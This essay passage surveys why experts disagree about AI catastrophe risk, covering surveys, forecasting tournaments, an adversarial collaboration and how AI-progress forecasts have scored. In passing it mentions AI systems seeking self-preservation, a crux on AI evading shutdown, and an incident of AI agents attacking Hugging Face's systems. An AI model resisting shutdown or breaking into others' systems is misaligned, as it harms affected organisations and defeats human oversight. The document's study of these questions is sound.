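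These are tendencies, and many respondents held views from both camps. Of all respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements.

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that a capable system will seek certain things, such as staying switched on, whatever its final goal. Only 21 percent knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. The less familiar people were with it, the more likely they were to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in people's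 answers.

Field suggests that skeptics may be unfamiliar with the research rather than opposed to its premises. If so, a good introduction to the subject would worry more people. But the correlation between familiarity and concern could be explained equally well by people who already fear AI having more reason to read about instrumental convergence than people who consider it a harmless tool. People can also know the idea without knowing the term, since 51 percent of respondents agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

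The way Field found respondents may have strengthened the correlation too. Most of the safety researchers, who were both well informed and worried, came from the Cambridge fellowship program that funded the survey. There were probably only seven safety researchers, since every average that Field reports for them is a whole number of sevenths. A correlation calculated without them would be a better guide to everyone else.

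An experiment within the survey tested whether reading a short passage changes people's views. Field randomly gave each person one of four passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, one each by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. People rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

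Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Reading an excerpt for five minutes is also a weak test of what a person would think after a month with the literature. Field doesn't say when people answered, but it can't have been before June 2024, when Aschenbrenner's essay came out.

### How belief in AGI feeds both hope and fear

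In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers whether they agreed that AGI is inevitable. About half agreed and a quarter disagreed. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed). Researchers who did not think AGI was inevitable were more likely to name hype (10 percent, compared with 2 percent of those who did).

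Hope and fear about AI can therefore both come from expecting it to become very capable. A machine that can do nearly everything people can might cure diseases or seize power, and someone who expects no such machine has little reason to hurry or to be afraid. In the LEAP forecasts, likewise, rapid progress raises both life expectancy and the risk of catastrophe.

The link between the two is weak, though, since about 95 percent of the believers gave some other main worry. The enthusiasts and the frightened may also be different people. Field's results suggest one possible difference between them, since respondents who wanted AGI soon tended to think that people could turn it off. Perhaps people who believe in AI's capability expect larger effects, and look forward to them only if they also believe humans can control it. A survey that asked the same large sample about both beliefs could test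 this.

Neither survey can show which belief came first. A researcher who wants to build AGI may find it comforting to think that someone will build it anyway.

### Jobs, money and distance

Sociologists have a different explanation, based on people's relationship to a technology. Harry Collins wrote that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that scientific results look more certain to people who never saw the messy work behind them. Donald MacKenzie, who studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, described a "certainty trough". The people who produce the knowledge have many doubts, and so do outsiders who distrust the enterprise. Managers and users, who are committed to the technology but one step away from that work, have the fewest. If the same pattern holds for AI, company heads and investors would be more certain about the technology than the engineers who train the models.

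O'Donovan and colleagues write that their survey supports "distance lends enchantment", though they did not test it directly. They found a wide range of worries among researchers, but a group can hold many opinions even if every member is completely certain. A direct test would be to ask engineers, managers and investors how confident they are in the same forecasts. O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents how much their jobs involve AI, but their paper does not compare answers on that basis. Most respondents worked at universities, and some only apply AI tools to other sciences, so they may be in the trough themselves.

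The evidence on whether money shapes researchers' opinions is mixed. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as one would expect from their financial interests. None of them named environmental damage as their main worry, compared with 2 percent of university researchers. But company researchers were also more worried about hype (7 percent against 4 percent) and slightly more worried about jobs (9 against 7), and an employee protecting the company's share price would be unlikely to raise either concern. Similar shares of industry researchers (43 percent) and academics (47 percent) said AI companies should need explicit permission to train on other people's work. AI Impacts had found that the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent in both industry and academia.

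These comparisons cover ordinary researchers, whose pay may depend little on what the public thinks of AI. They are much weaker evidence about founders with large shareholdings, and the London survey did not record what anyone owned. In the July 2026 letter, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked for tools to slow their own industry, which is another reason to doubt that money determines people's opinions.

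Careers could also bias specialists who worry about AI. A safety researcher whose job exists because AI may be dangerous has something to lose if it turns out to be safe, and colleagues' opinions may add to the pressure to stay worried. But many safety researchers chose the job because they were already worried. Researchers can't separate these effects with a survey taken at one moment. They would have to follow people from before they entered the field.

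Gender makes a difference to one worry in particular, bias in AI systems, which 8 percent of women and 4 percent of men named in the London survey. Women were also more likely to say that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. O'Donovan and colleagues had expected this because people in marginalized groups may notice different harms. Men made up 81 percent of the sample, so the overall ranking of worries mostly reflects men's views.

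### The persuasion tournament

If specialists disagreed because they had not heard each other's best arguments, a long discussion should bring their views closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this between June and October 2022 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and related subjects. They made forecasts on 59 questions, worked in teams, explained their reasoning and could earn money for persuading others.

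The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave human extinction from any cause a 6 percent chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 1 percent. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI at 3 percent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12 percent and 2.13 percent.

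In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months. They suspect that participants looked mainly for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when nobody will score a forecast for decades. In support, they point out that the people most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried the others were.

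That pattern could also arise without bias. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after it passes some threshold could agree with a skeptic about the next three years and disagree completely about 2100. The mistake about other people's views is harder to explain this way, though it may arise simply because worried people know a lot of other worried people.

Some participants blamed the stalemate on the tournament itself. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more concerned about AI than most, complained that it spread participants' efforts to persuade one another too thinly over 59 questions. Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) quotes him as saying he "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning", though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. Another participant doubted that written comments suited such complicated subjects.

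The groups differed in more than expertise. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. By one reader's account, 51 percent of the experts and 19 percent of the superforecasters dropped out, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual. The gap between 3 and 0.38 percent is therefore poor evidence that knowing more about AI makes people more afraid of it. The Forecasting Research Institute later found the two groups about equally accurate on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

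One result suggests that part of the disagreement has nothing to do with AI. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats. Some people apparently think the world is fragile in general, and a debate about language models is unlikely to change their minds.

### Twenty-two people who disagreed

The institute designed its next project, an adversarial collaboration, in response to complaints about the XPT. In this kind of project, people who disagree work together to find out why and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The project ran in April and May 2023, and the institute published the results in March 2024.

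Eleven of the 22 participants, nine superforecasters and two experts, were skeptics who had given extinction from AI less than a 1 percent chance in the XPT. The other eleven were safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organizers expected to put the risk above 10 percent. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, suggested many of this second group. Participants read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

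The main question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The question is narrower than the one AI Impacts asked, because it excludes a future in which AI takes control but people live on comfortably.

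The skeptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The discussion contributed little to this small convergence. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Some people may be unworried about AI because they don't know the arguments for concern, and the project tests this better than Field's five-minute reading does. The skeptics had read the case for concern and could describe it well, yet it persuaded almost none of them. But the institute chose people who had already heard such arguments during the XPT and remained unmoved, so an AI researcher who has never met the arguments might respond differently.

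Adversarial collaborations on any subject seldom end with one side adopting the other's view. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) drew on a survey of 29 scholars who had completed 13 such projects. About 34 percent said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24 percent said nobody had, and 41 percent said it was complicated. More often, the scholars came away understanding the problem better.

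### Looking for a crux

The 22 participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. They and the organizers came up with about 250, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. For each of the most promising cruxes, every participant estimated how likely the event in question was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

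In the institute's example, a worried participant starts at 25 percent and considers an event with a 20 percent chance. If the event happens, the estimate falls to 6.2 percent. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7 percent. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, which is 25 percent again. It must be, because anyone who expects new evidence to lower their estimate on average should lower it now. A good crux has large likely changes, even though they cancel out on average. In this example, the larger change is the less likely one.

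One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group will find, before 2030, that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap by about 5 percent on average, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that a single question could hardly narrow it much more, since two people who both expected the answer to settle their dispute would already disagree less. Several answers together might narrow it further, but the project did not measure how they overlap.

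The two groups also differed in their best cruxes, the questions whose answers were most likely to change their minds. The worried group's were about progress in alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. AI's effects on the economy by 2030, which are widely debated in public, would have changed few minds in either group.

The skeptics said they distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behavior. The Hugging Face attack may be such a demonstration, although breaking into another company's systems does not meet all the criteria in METR's question. The institute could learn a great deal by asking the same 22 people again.

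### Base rates, time and proof

The two groups' long-range forecasts show where they agree and where they part:

| Question | Skeptics' median | Worried group's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds people's cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
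| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI has displaced people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Both groups expect very capable AI this century. The second row shows that they disagree about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places.

Much of the disagreement is about when the harm would come. The groups were only 10 percentage points apart on the risk that, within 1,000 years, humanity would go extinct, lose half its population or have very low well-being. Spread evenly over ten centuries, a 30 percent risk comes to about 3.5 percent per century. The worried group put most of its risk before 2100. Its members want action now, while someone who expects the danger in 2450 can reasonably leave much of the work to later generations, who will understand the technology better.

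The groups also started from different base rates. A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases, so it depends on which cases count as similar. The skeptics began by observing that the world usually changes slowly. Our species has survived for roughly 3,000 centuries, so someone who knew nothing else might put the chance of extinction in the next one at around 1 in 3,000, or 0.03 percent. The worried group thought of what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. As people spread across the world, large mammals died out on most continents.

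Neither comparison fits AI well. None of those 3,000 centuries included machines more capable than people, and any species able to look back on its history must have survived it. People design AI, but the mammals did not design the humans who hunted them. Optimists on the podcast emphasized this difference, arguing that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave animals. History alone can't show which comparison is closer, but more research on AI may.

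The participants also disagreed about how far to trust an argument with many steps. Suppose catastrophe requires five things to go wrong in sequence. Someone who gives each step a 70 percent chance, once the earlier ones have happened, gets 0.7⁵, or 17 percent. Someone who gives each step 30 percent gets 0.24 percent. Moderate differences over each step can therefore produce a gap almost as wide as the one between the two groups. The skeptics' caution is sensible, because one badly mistaken step ruins the argument. But if a catastrophe could happen in several ways, a flaw in the argument for one of them does not show that AI is safe.

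Specialists may also disagree about who has to prove what. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from a research center at Georgetown University, recommends rating the evidence for a risk separately from the evidence against it. Suppose the evidence supports a risk with a weight of 5 percent and counts against it with a weight of 15 percent. The remaining 80 percent is ignorance. A skeptic looks at the 5 percent and asks for proof of danger, while a worried specialist sees only 15 percent against the risk and asks for proof of safety. They may agree completely about the evidence, but a single probability would not show that.

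Several skeptics found their own numbers alarming, which a legislator would miss if told only that the groups' estimates differ by a factor of more than 100. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1 percent chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance.

### Whether society can change that fast

Much of the remaining disagreement is about people and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as "normal technology", distinguish inventing a method from building products with it and from reorganizing work around those products, which is much slower. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. In fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill, rules slow adoption further. On this view, even a sudden leap in AI's abilities would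 change the world more gradually.

People who expect rapid change reply that earlier machines could not help with their own adoption, whereas a capable AI system could redesign the factory, write the software and train the staff. They also point out that some dangers don't depend on adoption. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though Hugging Face wasn't using them. The "normal technology" view is therefore a stronger argument against sudden mass unemployment than against an accident inside an AI company. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the attack did limited damage and that defenders learn from such incidents. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree, roughly, about whether the same would be true of much more capable agents.

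O'Donovan and colleagues believe their survey shows researchers treating AI as normal technology, because misuse, misinformation and jobs were each a more common main worry than existential risk. Those answers are weak evidence of how quickly researchers expect AI to change things. A person can worry about jobs because they expect millions of them to disappear within a few years.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tested the question of speed more directly in a 2025 pilot study. They asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that, before 2029, AI would improve as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 percent. Participants then estimated the chance again, supposing that AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended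 projects lasting a month. The medians rose to 20.5 percent for experts and 18 percent for superforecasters, so most of the gap disappeared.

The superforecasters and the experts still disagreed about what would follow. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption in one year. The superforecasters' median estimates were below 0.5 percent for all four, while the experts' were above 18 percent. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, but they remained far apart. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were divided on that, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

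Some of the 18 participants gave estimates that differed by several orders of magnitude, so with such a small group these medians could easily have come out differently. Most of the experts had experience forecasting AI, so they don't represent AI researchers in general. Still, the result agrees with the larger study in which economists and AI experts disagreed more about the effects of very capable AI than about when it will arrive.

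METR later found, in November 2026, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding is therefore relevant mainly to the question on which the two groups nearly agreed. Energy use would be a better test of the other question. If AI research speeds up threefold and the world's energy consumption keeps changing by a few percent a year, that will support the views of the superforecasters and of Narayanan and Kapoor.

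## Checking whether experts' forecasts have come true

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts in the XPT persuasion tournament three years earlier had given this an 8.6 percent chance, and superforecasters had given it 2.3 percent. Events with an 8.6 percent chance should still happen about one time in twelve, so one surprise can't show whether a forecaster is any good. Researchers therefore score many forecasts by the same rule.

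### How to score a forecast

The usual rule is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. On the olympiad question, the scores were:

- experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84
- superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95
- someone who treats every question as a coin flip: (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25

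The coin-flipper beat both groups on this question, but it scores 0.25 on every question, whatever the outcome. If AI had fallen short of gold, the experts would have scored 0.007 and the superforecasters 0.0005, both better than the coin-flipper.

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose someone believes an event has a 70 percent chance. If they say so, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If they say 100 percent, their expected score is a worse 0.30. In general, a person who believes *q* and states *p* expects a score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Murphy and colleagues chose the Brier score for LEAP's yes-or-no questions partly for this reason. For quantities, such as a test result at the end of the year, they use another rule that also rewards honesty.

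Brier scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions. If five out of a hundred events happen, someone who gives all hundred a 5 percent chance scores 0.0475 on average without knowing which five would happen. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average of 0.146 for an AI forecasting tournament that ran from December 2018 to December 2019 on Metaculus, a forecasting website. That is better than coin-flipping, but the score doesn't show whether the questions were hard. A more useful test compares forecasters with other people, or with a simple formula, on the same questions.

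### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on all of them, including questions on renewable energy and weapons as well as AI. The AI forecasts were much too low:

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
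|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no forecast, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both far worse than coin-flipping. But the four results are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, because all of them depended on language models improving quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier test, in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts from 2021 to 2023 and found that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI. That test adds less independent evidence than it seems to, because MATH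 was among his benchmarks too.

On climate technology, both groups instead overestimated progress. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 320,000 tonnes and the median expert 600,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts.

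The experts were therefore more accurate than the superforecasters on AI and less accurate on climate technology. They may have understood AI better, or they may expect rapid progress in whatever field they study. With only two fields to compare, it is hard to tell which.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both the groups compared here did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of XPT participants.

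Neither group's members could beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Combining the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the result was still no better than extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that such formulas suit many of the questions, which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But assuming no change would have produced very inaccurate forecasts for the AI benchmarks.

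*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first AI Impacts survey, anticipated this problem. It cites a long study in which political experts did worse than crude extrapolation. But it also notes that progress in fields such as computer hardware has been remarkably regular, even though nobody can predict individual breakthroughs. Experts who pay attention to trends might therefore do well.

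### Forecasts for 2025

A later group did much better on benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, about what would happen by the end of that year. The research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
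| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The forecasters had some help, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24 percent while the survey was still open. The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low, partly because some forecasters thought AI companies would avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous.

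Most of these forecasters had some experience in AI, but usually five years or less, and the AI Digest had found them mainly through its newsletter and social media, so they were not typical specialists. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between that half's forecasts for 2025 and everyone else's.

The experts did worse on questions about the wider world. They expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because many of them expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

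They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 percent did. They follow AI closely and correctly expected it to improve fast, yet they greatly overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

### Coding tests and time horizons

In late 2025, LEAP's experts forecast how well AI models would score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to score 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

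A five-year forecast that comes true within weeks was clearly too low, but the test had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The result differed from the forecast for 2026 by about three problems.

In spring 2026, LEAP's panelists forecast the longest software task, as measured by METR, that a model would complete four times out of five by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR's figure for that model was 27 minutes in late 2025. In May, the Mythos preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, passing the public's forecast with more than seven months left in the year. Naam's *The Most Important Charts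 in AI are Wrong*, written in November, puts the Mythos preview at 4 hours, which would also exceed the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts.

These measurements are less precise than they look. METR also estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that this estimate was 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could not determine the model's limit.

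A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can do takes more progress at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Nearly all the improvement between Claude Opus 4.5 and the Mythos preview was in the harder range, so it was probably a real advance.

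METR published a new version of its tests on 20 November 2026, adding far longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A year-end figure based on the new tests may not measure exactly what LEAP's panelists forecast in the spring.

### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous unsolved problems. In the late summer of 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked when AI would solve one of them or substantially help to solve it. The median expert gave this a 10 percent chance by the end of 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040.

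In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that its AI agents had found. Their proof identifies a point at which the equations for fluid flow break down, as TechSpot explains. The experts' forecast of 10 percent looks far too low, but the official answer for 2027 will almost certainly be "No".

The reason is that under the question's rules, the answer is "Yes" only if there are credible reports by the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, found a solution. Under the institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018), a solution qualifies for the prize only after a suitable journal or similar outlet has published it, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. A proof from September 2026 can't meet those conditions before September 2028. The institute could comment earlier without awarding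 the prize, but under its rules it will not accept requests to recognize a solution.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, read these rules before answering. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says they led him to put 2027 at 2 percent, although he gave 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. The table shows how much the rules matter:

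| How to score the 2027 forecast | Median expert (10%) | Mayland (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| By the official rules, if the answer is "No" | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| By whether AI solved a problem | 0.81 | 0.96 |

The same two forecasts are very accurate in one row and very inaccurate in the other. Many panelists who gave low probabilities mentioned the two-year rule, so their answers are weak evidence of what they thought AI could do. The 2030 question will be a fairer test, though the only prize so far was awarded more than seven years after the solution appeared.

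That excuse does not apply to other predictions. AI Impacts has now released its December 2024 survey, in which the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Institute said AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. A rival company solved it about 20 months after he spoke, but his forecast was much closer than those of the researchers or the Clay Institute's president. Mayland says Hassabis's statement influenced his own forecast more than anything else.

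### A scorecard for company leaders and everyone else

Hassabis fits a wider pattern that the writer Benjamin Todd describes. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

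Todd counts his own forecasts among the failures. He expected the best score on FrontierMath to be 32 percent by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 percent by September. LEAP's median expert had expected 75 percent by 2030. Todd thinks he misjudged how such scores rise. Going from 2 to 4 percent can take as much progress as going from 10 to 20 percent, so steady progress that adds only a few points at first can soon add many more.

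Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July. But Todd says most forecasters, including himself, were right to expect little effect on economic growth and employment by now.

He writes that readers would have done pretty well if they had assumed that whatever company leaders promised within 6 months would take 6 to 18. This is a generous verdict, because it allows a promise to take up to three times as long as stated. A year's delay hardly matters for a new coding tool, but at the same ratio, something promised in ten years might take 30. Nobody knows whether the ratio applies to longer forecasts. The dates leaders have predicted for human-level AI, which Murphy and colleagues say range from 2026 to 2029, are only starting to arrive.

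Leaders also rarely give probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. Someone who makes many bold statements will be right about some of them, and people remember those. A fair test would first list all the dated predictions each leader made in a given period, then check every one.

Todd published his scorecard in October 2026, before many of the forecasts had come due, which makes forecasters look too cautious. If AI has already passed the score predicted for December, the forecast is known to be too low in October, but no one can tell that a forecast was too high until December. For example, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high, but he could not count it as a miss in October. Early scoring can't explain why models reached 94 percent on FrontierMath so soon, but it affects any count of how many forecasts were too high or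 too low.

### The 2016 survey and the luck of the date

A different check, in 2023, made AI researchers look impressively accurate. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander reviewed the 2016 AI Impacts survey, in which 352 researchers had forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones. Of the milestones that could be judged, six had come earlier than the date by which the researchers gave them a 50% chance, and six had come later or were overdue. The researchers had given a 50% chance that AI would write a good high school history essay by 2023, and Alexander judged that it did so that year.

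Alexander then checked the 2022 survey, which repeated the same questions with mostly new respondents. Nine milestones had arrived earlier than forecast and none later. Researchers seemed at first to have become much worse at forecasting in six years.

But none of the milestones could have come late, because Alexander was writing in 2023 and the earliest even-odds date in the 2022 survey was 2024. Stronger evidence against the 2022 forecasts is that eight of the nine milestones came so early that researchers had given them less than a 10 percent chance of arriving by then. AI had reached some of them before the survey began. It beat top poker players in 2019, for example, but the researchers gave that milestone even odds of arriving by 2027.

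Alexander suspects that researchers in both surveys based their dates on how hard each task sounded. If "hard but not impossible" always means about six years, people asked in 2016 will say 2022 and people asked in 2022 will say 2028. If AI then reaches the milestone in 2023, the first group will look much more accurate than the second, though neither knew anything about the date. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical even-odds date moved three years later, about half the shift this habit alone would produce.

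The 2016 forecasts, which did well when checked in 2023, also look worse now. Researchers had given even odds that AI would prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals by 2066. In 2023 this forecast counted as neither early nor late, because AI had not yet done it and the date was far off. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, so the forecast was about 40 years too late.

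### Forecasts that were too optimistic

The best-known failed forecast about AI and jobs is Hinton's. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read medical scans better than they do. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton has since said he was thinking only of image analysis, but radiologists also choose which scans to order, carry out procedures and discuss results with other doctors. His forecast about the technology was much closer to right than his advice to stop training radiologists.

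Similarly, AI may do well on a test and still be much less useful at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's AI agents complete real research tasks there. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. That is rapid improvement, but it is still far below the 80 percent success rate that METR found for the Mythos preview on three-hour tasks.

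Naam uses these figures to argue that famous charts of AI progress badly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of that gap comes from how the researchers measure time. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, while people who know a particular piece of software may work up to ten times as fast. A full tenfold correction would reduce OpenAI's gap from 33 times to about three. The true correction is probably smaller, so a substantial gap remains, and Naam says it is growing.

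METR's new tests also show where AI is weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new ways of testing AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI intensively on tasks such as coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Forecasters mostly ask about those tasks for the same reason, so their questions may concentrate on what AI learns fastest.

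The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes a future in which AI soon takes over AI research. Three assessments of its accuracy differ, but all could be right because they address different questions. Todd says that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as it forecast, which makes it one of the most accurate predictions he checked. Its forecast of the largest AI company's revenue in September 2026 was too low, at $38 billion a year compared with about $65 billion. Mowshowitz thinks AI's speedup of research is several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam says the scenario overstates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100.

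AI companies' revenue is a useful check on benchmark results because it measures how much customers spend on AI. It has grown faster than even enthusiasts expected, which is evidence against the idea that models do well only on tests. But revenue doesn't show whether AI companies make a profit, or whether their customers profit from using AI. A company may pay for AI for a year before finding out whether it was worth buying.

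### Accuracy and estimates of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the likelihood of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones. Policymakers therefore can't settle the disagreement about risk simply by finding the most accurate forecasters and adopting their estimates.

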